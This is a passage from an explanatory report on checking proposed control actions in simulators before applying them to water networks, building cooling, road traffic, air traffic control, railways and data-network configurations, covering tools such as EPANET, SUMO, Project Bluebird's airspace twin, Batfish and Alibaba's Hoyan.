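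SA Water, South Australia's water utility, copies its live model into separate software and tries out scenarios there. In Autodesk's *SA Water is advancing their digital maturity with live water network modelling* (2026), an SA Water employee says the model gained acceptance mainly through its use during real outages, when crews saw how closely it matched events. This is a supplier's account without error figures, but outages test a model better than routine days do because they push flows through unusual routes.

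### What happens between two balanced states

EPANET computes a series of balanced states, typically an hour apart, and leaves out the seconds in which the water speeds up or slows down. Moving water in a long main has a great deal of momentum. If a valve stops it suddenly, a pressure wave runs back along the pipe, and the extra head is

ΔH = a × Δv / g,

where a is the speed of the wave, Δv the change in the water's speed and g the acceleration of gravity. In the invented town's main, the water moves at about 1 metre a second by day, and a wave in a metal pipe travels at roughly 1,000. Slamming a valve shut at the district end would add about 100 m of head to a pipe that normally has 25 m there. To avoid the full surge, the operator has to take longer than the wave needs to travel to the tank and back, which is about six seconds, and in practice much longer. EPANET gives the same result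 for a valve that closes in one second and one that closes in ten minutes.

A pump that stops suddenly sends out a wave of low pressure instead, which can draw dirty groundwater in through leaks. Checking for either wave requires a different simulator, called a hydraulic transient model. According to the engineering consultancy WSP, such a model can indicate the fastest safe speed and order for closing valves and hydrants, but it must include every pipe and the dynamic characteristics of the equipment. A proposal would also have to specify how fast each valve moves, so "close valve 12" would not be enough.

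EPANET also leaves out sediment. Fine particles settle in pipes where water moves slowly or always in the same direction. When the flow reverses or speeds up, it can lift them and turn the tap water brown. When flow reverses in an EPANET pipe, the program only reverses the order of the water parcels in it. The simulated pressures and chlorine levels may therefore all be within limits while the real pipe releases years of deposits. But EPANET does calculate the direction and speed of every flow, so the acceptance criteria can flag any pipe where the flow reverses or moves faster than it has in months. This check takes little extra work and guards against the unfamiliar schedules that a search may produce.

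EPANET also treats every pipe as always full, so it cannot show what happens when a drained section refills and trapped air has to escape. A repair plan that empties a main therefore needs a separate procedure.

Chlorine models need their own calibration. Engineers can measure how fast chlorine decays in the water by filling glass bottles and testing them one after another. Bottle tests can't measure how fast it reacts with the pipe wall, which varies with the pipe's age, material and temperature. *Chlorine Concentration Modelling and Supervision in Water Distribution Systems* states that full-scale use of chlorine models to supervise networks is far from a reality, and proposes continually re-estimating the models' parameters from live data.

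### AI agents that run pumps

The recent studies of AI pump control took place almost entirely in simulators. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A language model reads descriptions of local events and forecasts demand on a five-level scale. A smaller model uses the forecast and the state of the network to set the pumps and valves. The language model doesn't control the pumps directly because it may propose physically impossible actions and responds too slowly.

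The second model learned by running the pumps in EPANET and was tested in the same simulator, on a standard example network with 92 demand points. The aim was to keep the pressure near 60 psi (42 m), and always between 20 and 100 psi, while using little energy.

| Controller | Below minimum pressure | Above maximum pressure | Energy (MWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterAdmin, six-hour forecast | 15.0% | 7.6% | 0.85 |
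| The same kind of controller without the language model | 17.7% | 19.6% | 2.96 |
| EPANET's built-in rules | 3.1% | 93.5% | 30.01 |

On average, WaterAdmin kept pressure far closer to 60 psi than the simple rules did, which supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion that it keeps pressure more reliably. But it violated the minimum pressure, which exists so that people on high ground have water, more often than the simple rules did, at rates of 15 to 20% depending on the length of the forecast. Training penalised violations but did not rule them out. A simulation check with a firm lower limit would have stopped many of these actions, since the violations occurred in the same simulator that the check would use.

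The energy figures need the same caution. The built-in rules used 35 times as much energy as WaterAdmin and pushed the pressure over the maximum almost all the time, which no utility would tolerate, so the comparison does not show what a well-run network would save. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. ChatGPT-4o wrote the example event descriptions after being told the demand level each should reflect. If the test descriptions were written the same way, the forecaster was partly recovering the demand level given to ChatGPT-4o, a hint that news of a real football match would not contain.

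*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a system that simulates the water network of a district of Amman in EPANET. A small language model running on a local computer writes reports on the network's health. The part that would control equipment is still under development.

Language models can also make mistakes when setting up the simulation. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (2025) uses them to write the code that runs EPANET, and notes that their training data contained little such code. A script that runs without an error may still switch the wrong pump, so a check should compare the action in the simulation results with the proposed one.

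Speed matters less for checking an action than for training a controller. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for controllers that learn by trial and error, found EPANET slow for training and notes that EPANET's developers built it for what-if analysis. Checking one pump schedule is that kind of analysis. Developers who need millions of runs often use a learned simulator, a machine-learning model trained to predict a slower simulator's output. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) develops its chlorine-dosing controllers this way. Such a controller can exploit errors in the learned simulator that EPANET does not share, so its actions need at least a check in EPANET before anyone considers trying them on a live water system.

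### Heating and cooling

District heating sends hot water from a central plant through pipes to many buildings, so the same balance of flow and head applies. Temperature changes travel with the water, which at 1 metre a second takes well over an hour to reach a building five kilometres away. A cut in the plant's supply temperature would look harmless in any check that stopped sooner. In *How to validate a district heating digital twin against measured field data*, Fluidit warns that nobody should trust such a twin with important decisions until its results have been compared with measurements. This warning runs somewhat against Fluidit's commercial interest, since it sells the software.

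Many individual buildings have no detailed simulator. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented live trials of AI cooling. A team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane controlled the chillers that cool water for air conditioning at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. A physics-based model of an older building takes a lot of work to create, and the team had none that was accurate enough, so they trained neural networks on the chiller plants' operating records.

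In the records, the existing controller followed fixed rules and hardly ever varied many of its settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, often ignoring the settings. Their predictions were accurate on past data but useless for choosing an action. As in the calibration problem, the data lacked the changes that the model later had to judge. Luo and colleagues found the fault by having the networks predict how energy use would change if a chiller's temperature setting moved by half a degree Fahrenheit, then comparing the predictions with engineers' expectations. They then favoured data from days when the AI was in control, because it tried a wider range of settings.

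Every five minutes, the system generated about 100,000 candidate actions that respected 59 fixed limits on the settings. It then predicted the effect of each on 24 measured quantities, such as temperatures and flows. It kept an action only if

μ + α × σ ≤ u,

where u is the limit, μ the average prediction of several networks, σ the spread among them and α a chosen degree of caution. With invented numbers, a predicted peak of 45 degrees against a limit of 46 passes if the spread is 0.4 and α is 2, but fails if the spread is 0.6. The rule therefore demands more room where the networks disagree. It doesn't help where they all make the same mistake, as they did when they ignored the settings. The building's own control system ran further safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on.

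The trials lasted three months at each site. The AI and the existing controller alternated daily, and the team compared only hours with similar weather and load, leaving out the first two hours after each switch. Energy use fell by 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex. Both controllers broke some of the limits, and the AI kept to them about as often as the existing controller did.

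Because these are live measurements, they are stronger evidence than any of the pump studies. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI saved less when it was hot and the chillers were near capacity, so the savings over a whole year may be lower. But Trane had tuned the existing controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on. The team could not switch off individual safeguards and compare results, so nobody knows how much the prediction check contributed.

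*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment, and says that control returned to the existing rules whenever the AI found no safe action. It does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one used there.

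Luo and colleagues could let an AI learn on the live system because a mistake would do little harm. The facility managers tolerated small violations of the measured limits, and a building that gets a degree too warm can be cooled again within hours. Temperature sensor readings drifted during the trials and jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors, and the team retrained the networks every day on all the data so far. A water utility could likewise update the pipe coefficients in its simulation from each day's measurements, without letting the AI experiment on the supply.

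## Simulating road, rail and air traffic, where people respond to the action

A traffic simulator has to predict what people will do as well as how vehicles move, because drivers, passengers and airlines notice a change and adjust to it. In a water network, by contrast, water flows through a pipe the same way whoever set the pump schedule.

### Moving cars one at a time

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center. It is "microscopic", meaning it moves each car separately, usually in steps of one second. The user supplies a map of the roads, a signal plan and a list of trips, each with a departure time and a route.

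A car-following rule sets each car's speed. SUMO's default rule assumes, roughly, that drivers go as fast as they can while still being able to stop if the car ahead brakes. A driver with reaction time τ and braking rate b covers a distance of vτ before braking and v²/2b afterwards. If the car ahead is moving at speed u and the gap is g, the highest safe speed is

v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + u² + 2bg).

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 4.5 metres per second squared, a driver 30 m behind a stationary car can safely drive at 45 km/h. If snow cuts the braking to 1.5, the safe speed is 29 km/h. The simulator lowers the speed if the car cannot accelerate to the safe speed quickly enough or the speed limit is lower, and subtracts a random amount for imperfect driving. It treats a red light as a stationary car at the stop line.

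Simulated detectors count passing cars, as wire loops under real roads do. To calibrate the model, engineers adjust drivers' reaction times, acceleration and the number of trips until the simulated counts, queues and travel times match measured ones. Two different errors can explain the same reading. For example, a long queue may form because many cars arrive or because drivers set off slowly. A detector at the stop line cannot distinguish between these causes, because it counts only the cars that get through.

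In a hypothetical example, a main road crosses a side street at a signal with a 60-second cycle. The light is green for 30 seconds on the main road and 22 seconds on the side street, and no cars move during the other 8 seconds, while the lights change. In each cycle, 11 cars arrive on the main road and 7 on the side street, evenly spaced. An AI proposes moving 5 seconds of green time from the side street to the main road.

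The calibrated model lets one queueing car through every 2 seconds. It predicts that the average wait will fall from 11.8 to 8.2 seconds on the main road and rise from 15.7 to 20.1 on the side street. Total waiting falls by about 4% and both queues still clear in every cycle, so the plan passes.

If each vehicle really needs 2.6 seconds, perhaps because many are lorries, the side street's 17 seconds of green let only 6.5 vehicles through per cycle. After an hour, the queue is 28 vehicles and about 210 m long, which may block the next junction. The error didn't show under the old plan because its longer green cleared the side street even at 2.6 seconds per vehicle, so the detectors counted 11 and 7 vehicles per cycle whether or not the assumed time was right.

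### A second simulator in place of the street

*Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei and colleagues, 2023) measures how badly a signal controller performs when cars behave differently from those it trained on. The controller learned by trial and error in the CityFlow simulator, where cars accelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared and set off without delay. The researchers then ran it with slower cars in SUMO, another simulator. The experiment involved no real streets or drivers, although the paper calls SUMO the real world.

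Four settings represent light loads, heavy loads, rain and snow. In the snow setting, cars accelerate at only 0.5 metres per second squared, so a car starting from rest needs 8.9 seconds instead of 3.9 to cross a 20-metre junction. The average trip took 111 seconds in CityFlow but 159 to 332 seconds in SUMO.

To reduce the difference, the researchers used grounded action transformation (GAT), a technique from robotics. A forward model, trained on data from the target world, predicts the result of an action there. An inverse model then estimates which action would produce the same result in the training simulator, and the software carries out that action instead. For example, if a green light would clear only a few cars on a snowy road, the software picks a signal phase that leaves a similar queue in CityFlow, so the controller learns from the effects its choices would have in the snow.

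The forward model can be badly wrong about situations it has rarely seen. The researchers' version, UGAT, therefore makes the substitution only when the models' estimated uncertainty is below its recent average. In *Prompt to Transfer*, Da, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried a different remedy, PromptGAT. They told GPT-4 the weather, the type of road and the number of vehicles, asked it how quickly vehicles would accelerate, brake and set off, and gave the answers to the forward model. They used the same pair of simulators and acknowledge that the whole experiment runs from one simulation to another.

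| Setting in SUMO | No correction | Basic GAT | PromptGAT | UGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light loads | 159 | 156 | 155 | 145 |
| Heavy loads | 177 | 181 | 174 | 165 |
| Rain | 206 | 214 | 198 | 183 |
| Snow | 332 | 319 | 310 | 284 |

*Average travel time in seconds. Every controller took about 111 seconds in CityFlow.*

UGAT removed only 19% to 30% of the increase in travel time, and the basic method made the increase larger in two of the four settings. PromptGAT's gains over no correction were 3 to 22 seconds, which is small compared with the uncorrected controller's standard deviation between runs of 55 to 109 seconds.

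The table also overstates what better control could achieve, because slow cars take longer under any signal plan. A controller trained directly on the slow cars would have shown how much of the increase was avoidable, but neither paper includes one.

The uncorrected figures matter most for a simulation check, because a check that used CityFlow's default cars would have predicted 111 seconds for a controller that took 332 seconds in the snow setting. An operator could reduce this kind of error by adjusting the simulated cars to the day's weather before each check. GPT-4's estimates are weak evidence of how to do this, since the researchers compared them only with values they had chosen themselves. Speeds recorded on snowy days would be better evidence.

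### Drivers who change their plans

Those four settings change how people drive, but not where or when they do it. A new signal plan can change all three.

Suppose the invented town retimes every signal along its main road, which carries 660 cars an hour. A motorway reaches the same destination in 20 minutes and has plenty of spare room. With x cars an hour, the trip along the main road takes

9 + x/60 minutes,

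which is also 20 minutes for 660 cars, so no driver has a reason to switch. The new signals let more cars through, and the trip now takes 9 + x/66 minutes. In return, drivers on the side streets wait longer, by 240 minutes an hour in total.

| | Cars per hour on the main road | Trip on the main road (minutes) | Time saved on the main road (driver-minutes per hour) | Net saving after side-street delays |
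|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 660 | 20 | – | – |
| New plan, same routes | 660 | 19 | 660 | 420 |
| New plan, after rerouting | 726 | 20 | 0 | **−240** |

A simulator that keeps drivers on fixed routes predicts a saving of 420 driver-minutes an hour. But a 19-minute trip attracts drivers from the motorway until the main road is no faster than the motorway, at 726 cars an hour. Drivers on both routes then gain nothing, drivers on the side streets are worse off, and the town's main road carries 10% more traffic.

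The gain disappears completely only because the motorway takes 20 minutes however many people use it. If more traffic made it slower, the 66 drivers who left would shorten the trip for those who stayed, and part of the gain would remain.

Engineers can include rerouting by running the simulation repeatedly, letting some drivers switch to a faster route after each run, until nobody can save time by switching. SUMO includes a tool for this. In the example, it would have found the 726 cars, and the plan would have been rejected. But the engineers must then assume how many drivers know both routes and how large a saving makes them switch. Data from the old plan are little help with these assumptions if the two routes have always taken equally long.

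Some people also change their departure time. A driver who used to leave at 7:00 to avoid the queue may now leave at 7:30, which brings part of the queue back. Others may stop complying, such as pedestrians who start crossing on red because the new plan makes them wait longer. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that relationships observed under one policy may not hold under another.

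A field trial could measure the size of these responses, but it could not switch between the old and new plans every day, as the chiller trials did. Drivers may need weeks to discover that a route has become faster, so a one-day trial would measure the gain before rerouting removed it. The town would have to record the predicted delay in advance, keep the new plan for weeks, and take measurements on the motorway and the side streets too. It would also need a comparable road with unchanged signals, because traffic varies with the season.

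### Project Bluebird and the London airspace

Pilots must follow air traffic controllers' instructions and cannot switch to another route just because it looks quicker. The main uncertainty is therefore how soon the pilot acts and how fast the aircraft then climbs, descends or turns.

Project Bluebird is a British research project that develops AI air traffic controllers and a simulator to train and test them. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. More than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator, a digital twin of the high-altitude airspace that controllers at the London Area Control Centre manage. The team has records of over 20 million flights since 2016, with radar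 positions about every six seconds.

The twin simulates aircraft in the sectors the AI controls and replays recorded flights elsewhere, so that traffic arrives as it did on a real day. The replayed traffic cannot react to the AI, and no neighbouring controller can object to a late handover unless a person plays that role.

Eurocontrol's BADA, the standard model of aircraft performance, gives each aircraft type a single climb and descent profile. The Bluebird team replaced BADA's fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn at random from patterns in the recorded flights, so the same instruction produces a slightly different flight in each run. BADA's energy equations still apply, so the results stay physically plausible. The twin can also delay the pilot's response. The AI receives only a wind forecast, while the simulated aircraft fly in the "true" wind.

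The team tested the twin's accuracy by starting it from recorded positions and instructions from one week of July 2019 and comparing its most likely flights with the real ones. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft there, the average error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA. Descent is the hardest phase to predict because airlines and airspace procedures differ.

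An error of 566 feet per minute would use up more than half the required vertical separation of 1,000 feet within a minute. Controllers give instructions in ways that make them less dependent on such predictions. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, explain that trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. A controller can clear an aircraft to climb to a level 1,000 feet below another one, and the two stay separated whether the climb takes two minutes or four. Checking that instruction requires little accuracy in predicting the climb rate. The check would need a much better prediction if an AI relied on one aircraft descending quickly enough to pass beneath another.

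Simulating random variation also takes computing time. The twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so looking ten minutes ahead takes 12 seconds. A hundred random versions would take 20 minutes one after another, so a live check would have to run them in parallel. Even if none of the hundred runs contained a conflict, the true conflict rate could still be as high as about 3%.

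### Examining an AI controller like a trainee

The Bluebird team uses the twin to assess AI controllers as whole systems. The assessment follows the five-month basic course for NATS trainees. It takes place in Medway, a fictional sector, and has about 30 practice exercises. The AI's developers never see the final exercises. An instructor watches three 30-minute runs and writes a report on each, covering safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then rates each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the AI passes only if every area is satisfactory. The assessment leaves out radio communication and human factors, which real trainees must master.

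Carvell and colleagues prefer instructors' judgment to purely numerical scores because a controller can keep every aircraft separated and still work in a way that leaves no room for a mistake. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes that instructors also judge interpretability, including whether the agent's solutions fit standard radio phrases.

Two AI controllers, Hawk and Falcon, took the assessment in January and August 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas in the first round but satisfactory in three in the second, close to a pass. An article published by CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, confirms that the agents failed the first test but attributes one agent's trouble to a lack of processing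 power, not its logic. That would still be a serious fault in live traffic, since an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers a nautical mile every eight seconds.

The assessment also depends on how closely the twin matches the college's own simulator. Across 31 practice exercises, the average differences in position stayed well below the limits instructors had suggested, 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically, which are half the minimum separation between aircraft. Errors for individual aircraft could still have been larger than the averages. And because the comparison is between two simulators, it is stronger evidence that the exam is fair than that the simulated flights are realistic.

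### How close Bluebird is to live traffic

The team does not yet claim that its twin is accurate enough for its intended use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence such a claim would need. The twin cannot yet represent holding patterns, and it treats a minimum speed instruction as an exact one. The records also misstate some instructions. Controllers often tell pilots to descend when ready, but the system may log this as an order to descend at once. A simulated aircraft would then descend too early, so the team uses radar data to work out how long the pilot waited and corrects the logged instruction.

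NATS originally described the project's goal as the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. The more modest first step is a shadow trial, in which the AI makes decisions from live data but nobody sends them to pilots. Researchers compare the AI's decisions with those of the human controllers. The project aims to run such trials before it concludes in 2026, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed the shadow trial as an aim, although the team had recently gained access to a live data feed.

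A shadow trial is a good test of whether the twin keeps up with real traffic, but a weaker test of the AI's decisions. If the AI would have turned an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the real traffic no longer shows what the turn would have led to. From then on, the researchers have to rely on the twin again.

The technology's first operational use was in recruitment. NATS (2026) reports that a platform derived from the twin helped assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. Pepper and colleagues suggest that AI controllers, even if they never direct real aircraft, could also stand in for human controllers inside the twin. Planners could then test how controllers might respond to a new route before paying for trials with people. This would partly address the problem of predicting human responses, provided the AI controllers react as people do.

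### Rescheduling trains

Trains can overtake only where the track allows it. The interlocking, the safety equipment that links signals and switches, prevents a dispatcher from setting conflicting routes. A bad rescheduling decision therefore usually causes delays rather than collisions.

Rescheduling means choosing a new order and new times after a disruption. Suppose a single-track section takes six minutes to cross. Train A is due to enter from the west at 10:00 and train B from the east at 10:08. Train A breaks down, and the crew expects to need five minutes to fix it. If B waits for A, A is five minutes late and B is three minutes late, a total of eight. If B goes first, A cannot enter until 10:14 and the total is fourteen, so holding B passes the check.

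If the repair takes ten minutes, holding B causes eighteen minutes of delay in total, four more than sending it first. The simulator moved both trains correctly, but the repair time a person had promised was wrong. A re-check at 10:08, when B is ready and A is still broken down, would let the dispatcher send B first after all.

With many trains, each such choice affects the next, and there are soon too many combinations to try. Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent (2020) introduced a simplified simulator for this problem in *Flatland-RL*, developed with the Swiss railway company SBB. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) describes how Flatland divides a flat map into cells that contain track, switches or stations. Each train has a starting position, a direction, a target station and a constant speed. The software directs the trains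 at each step and has to change the plan when disruptions occur.

*Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) reports that the best entries used operations research, the established mathematics of planning and scheduling, although several learning-based entries were promising. The competition compared these methods on a simplified railway. Flatland generates its networks at random, so a dispatcher could not use them to check tomorrow's timetable for a live railway. Its trains also run at constant speeds, which leaves out braking distances and slow starts on wet rails.

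On railways, the people who respond are mainly passengers. If a dispatcher cancels a train, its passengers crowd onto the next one, which then has to stop longer at every platform. Some take another line and cause delays there. A simulator that models trains but not passengers would miss both effects.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, studies AI assistance for railways, air traffic and power grids. It uses an open simulator for each: Flatland for railways, BlueSky for air traffic, and Grid2Op, described earlier, for power grids. Researchers can use these to compare assistants under repeatable conditions, but they also need to test how the dispatcher or controller responds to the advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on research into how grid operators make decisions and how controllers read AI advice. One of the works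 it cites argues for software that helps people examine their own hypotheses, rather than software that recommends and explains an answer.

### What procedures make predictable

Drivers must stop at a red light, but they choose their route, their departure time and whether to drive at all. So a simulation of a signal plan can predict traffic fairly well over the next few minutes, if it includes the right cars, but much less well over the next few months. On railways and in controlled airspace, the operator makes most of those choices. The remaining uncertainty is about matters such as how long a repair takes or how steeply an aircraft descends, which engineers can estimate from records.

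That advantage applies to routine operation. A pilot with a medical emergency or a failed radio may have to deviate from the last instruction, and a simulator has few examples from which to predict the result. The Bluebird team excludes emergency, military and police flights from its radar data. Users of the twin can add events such as a radio failure, but only by hand. For live use, Keane and colleagues want the twin to warn when traffic leaves the conditions the twin was built for, so that an AI controller could hand control back.

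People are also freer to respond when decisions cover hours instead of minutes. In September 2026 the American government presented SMART, an $875 million tool that gives the Federal Aviation Administration's traffic managers recommendations on routes and schedules. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart, and a person accepts or rejects each recommendation. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that SMART will start as a pilot project at three airports in the Washington area. The supplier, Air Space Intelligence, already sells similar software to airlines, whose dispatchers use it to plan flights.

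Airlines can respond to a new traffic plan much as drivers respond to new signals. If SMART recommends a route because it is empty, and several airlines' software selects the same route, it may be full by the time the flights arrive. Checking a recommendation would have to include the flights that airlines will reroute because of it. Past flight plans would help only partly, because dispatchers made them under the old system.

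## Testing network configurations and controller programs

A data network should be easy to simulate because each router follows its configuration, a text file that can run to thousands of lines. But a configuration change alters the rules for how the network will respond later. When an operator opens a breaker or starts a pump, the change affects what the system is doing now, and the operator can compare the new flows with the predicted ones. After a faulty configuration change, traffic may look normal for months because the faulty rule applies only when a certain link fails or when someone changes a different router.

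A check therefore has to cover many conditions that don't exist yet. In a network of 2,000 routers, about 2 million pairs could fail together. Changes are also frequent. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google sends thousands of configuration changes a day to its wide-area network, which links distant sites.

### A missing line with no symptoms

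Routers learn where to send traffic by exchanging announcements under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each announcement names a block of addresses that the sender can reach. The block 1.0.0.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses that begin with 1.0.0, while 1.0.0.0/8 covers all 16.8 million whose first number is 1. If several routes cover an address, the router uses the one for the smallest block. A route policy is a numbered list of steps for accepting, rejecting or altering announcements, and the router applies the first step that matches.

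*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that Alibaba planned on its wide-area network. Two routers at a data centre, M1 and M2, sent traffic for 1.0.0.0/24 through router A on the old network, and engineers wanted to send it through router B on the new one. They had already given M1 and M2 a policy for B's route announcements. Step 10 was meant to reject everything and step 20 to accept 1.0.0.0/24, so that the engineers would only have to delete step 10 on the day of the change. But M1's policy had no step 20, an omission that had no effect as long as step 10 was in place.

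Batfish is an open-source program that finds such faults by calculating how a network with a given set of configurations would forward traffic, an approach called model-based analysis. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) describe four stages in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*.

For Alibaba's change, the first stage would translate each router's configuration into a common format, since every manufacturer has its own language. The second would work out each router's routes from the links in service and the announcements from outside, repeating the exchange of announcements until nothing changes. With step 10 gone, M2 accepts the route from B and announces it to A. M1 still rejects the route from B, and it doesn't get the route from A either, because BGP's loop protection stops A from passing it on. So M1 falls back on its broad route for 1.0.0.0/8, which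 leads to A. The third stage would test whether the result has the properties the engineers want. The fourth would explain any violation with an example packet, which here would travel from M1 to A, then to M2, and only then to B.

Whether the change passes depends on which property the engineers check. It passes if they check that the data centre can still reach the addresses, because every packet arrives, and even if they check that all the traffic leaves through B. Alibaba's engineers also required both routers to install the new route. Using Hoyan, their own model-based tool, they found that M1 had not installed it and that the detour would overload the link between A and M2.

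The model also has to behave like the manufacturer's software. Once step 10 is gone, M1's policy apparently has no step that matches B's announcement. Some manufacturers' routers reject unmatched announcements and others accept them. M1 rejects them, but a model that assumed it accepts them would have shown both routers using B, and the test would have given a false pass.

### Running the manufacturers' own software

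Emulation avoids that assumption by running the real device software on virtual machines. Microsoft built an emulator called CrystalNet for its Azure cloud to test changes to a large network before anyone makes them (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017). It loads the production configurations into virtual routers, so engineers can type the same commands as on the live system.

For Alibaba's change, an emulator would start virtual copies of M1, M2, A and B, connect them with virtual links and feed in the announcements that outside networks would send. Once the routes settled, an engineer would delete step 10 on both data-centre routers, wait for the routes to settle again and read the forwarding tables. The virtual M1 would reject B's route even if the engineer didn't know the rule, because M1's own software applies it.

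The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017) says Microsoft designed CrystalNet to help prevent nearly 70% of the bugs that cause network downtime. That figure is the share of bugs CrystalNet targets, not a measured reduction. The same report attributes 6% of outages to human error, not including configuration errors, which Liu and colleagues list separately. It attributes about six times as many to bugs in router software, which a model of how routers are supposed to behave can't find.

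An emulator shows what happens under one set of conditions at a time, whereas Batfish can analyze every possible packet. A prototype by Krentsel and colleagues combines the two. It emulates the routers with an open-source program, extracts their forwarding tables and passes them to Batfish's verification stage. Starting the virtual routers takes a few minutes to tens of minutes, but the network settles much faster after later changes.

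| Fault | Does model-based analysis find it? | Does emulation find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or mistyped policy step | Yes, if a property covers it | Yes, if a test covers it |
| Undocumented behaviour of one manufacturer's software | Only after someone adds it to the model | Yes, if the situation arises in the test |
| Bug in router software | No | Yes, if the virtual router runs the same version and the test triggers the bug |
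| Fault or full memory in the forwarding chip | No | No |
| Overloaded link | Only with an added traffic calculation | Only with an added traffic calculation |
| Rare combination of failures | Yes, if the software calculates that case | Yes, if someone emulates that case |

Neither method tests the hardware. A physical router forwards packets with specialized chips, which an emulator replaces with ordinary code on a server. Suppose a chip has room for 1,000,000 routes and a change raises the number to 1,050,000. The change passes in the emulator because the virtual router stores all the routes in the server's memory, but the physical router cannot store the last 50,000. Both methods produce the number of routes, so an engineer who knows the chip's limit can add it to the acceptance criteria.

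Virtual routers on a few servers can't carry a data centre's traffic, so testers have to calculate the load on each link from the forwarding tables and traffic records.

### How well the models match

Krentsel and colleagues argue that models can't keep up with real routers. Their strongest evidence is a 2025 trial in which they gave Batfish 1,500 production configurations from Google's network. All 1,500 failed at the first stage because they used features Batfish doesn't support. The paper also describes faults that arise only when equipment from different manufacturers interacts. In one case, a router sent an unusual but valid announcement that crashed another manufacturer's routing software and caused a partial outage.

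They also surveyed 30 network engineers and interviewed ten more. About two thirds of those surveyed had heard of network verification, and 30% had tried to use it. Among those familiar with the tools, 74% named missing features or protocols as one of the biggest barriers. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and the researchers recruited participants through online forums and personal contacts. Google's network is also far from typical.

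Brown and colleagues, who developed Batfish, report that many large companies use it. They acknowledge that a model may not match reality, but they rarely traced errors to differences between software versions. Most errors came from situations that manufacturers don't document, such as a configuration that refers to an undefined route policy. Since 2019 the developers have looked for such errors by running unusual configurations in an emulator and correcting the model. They point out that an imperfect model can still find serious mistakes, such as two devices with the same address.

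Batfish produces an error when it can't read a configuration, as the state estimator did when it failed to solve in 2003, but not when it interprets a line differently from the router.

Alibaba has published the most detailed record of such differences. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020) called the company's system, Hoyan, the first reported large-scale deployment of configuration verification on a global network. According to Yuan and colleagues, who withhold exact counts as confidential, Hoyan now covers more than 2,000 routers, checks on the order of 100 changes a week and prevents on the order of ten incidents a year. It calculates the routes in 6.6 minutes and the traffic in another 3.6, using ten servers.

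The share of Alibaba's network incidents caused by misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5%. A share can fall because other incidents became more common, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Of every 100 incidents at the start, 56 came from misconfiguration and 44 from other causes. If the 44 stayed the same, a 5% share means about 2 incidents from misconfiguration. If the 44 tripled as the network grew, it means about 7, which is still far below 56. It isn't clear from these figures how much of the drop Hoyan caused, because Alibaba may have improved its procedures in other ways too.

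The mistakes Hoyan caught in 2024 were often simple. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 32 cases. On that total, twelve involved wrong commands, such as a mistyped name, and eleven came from flaws in the plan. Another five were existing misconfigurations that the planned change would have activated, like M1's missing step. A person reviewing only the new commands would probably miss these five, because the new commands are correct.

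Hoyan also simulates the current network every day and compares the results with measured routes and traffic. Between September 2022 and March 2023, these comparisons found probably 52 problems, judging by the reported percentages. More than half were in the monitoring data, mainly missing routes and an outdated map of the network. Only about three were undocumented behaviours of particular manufacturers' equipment. This differs from the Batfish developers' experience partly because Hoyan depends on live data about routes and traffic, while Batfish works mainly from configuration files and conditions that the user supplies. When a check uses live data, the copy of the network can be a larger source of error than the simulator.

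The undocumented behaviours take the most effort to explain. On one link, Hoyan predicted far less traffic than the monitors measured. It had split the traffic between two paths of equal cost, as the configuration implied, but the real router sent everything down one. The engineers eventually asked the manufacturer and learned that its routers, unlike other manufacturers', set a path's cost to zero if the path uses a certain kind of preset tunnel. This was one of 16 newly discovered behaviours that vary between manufacturers.

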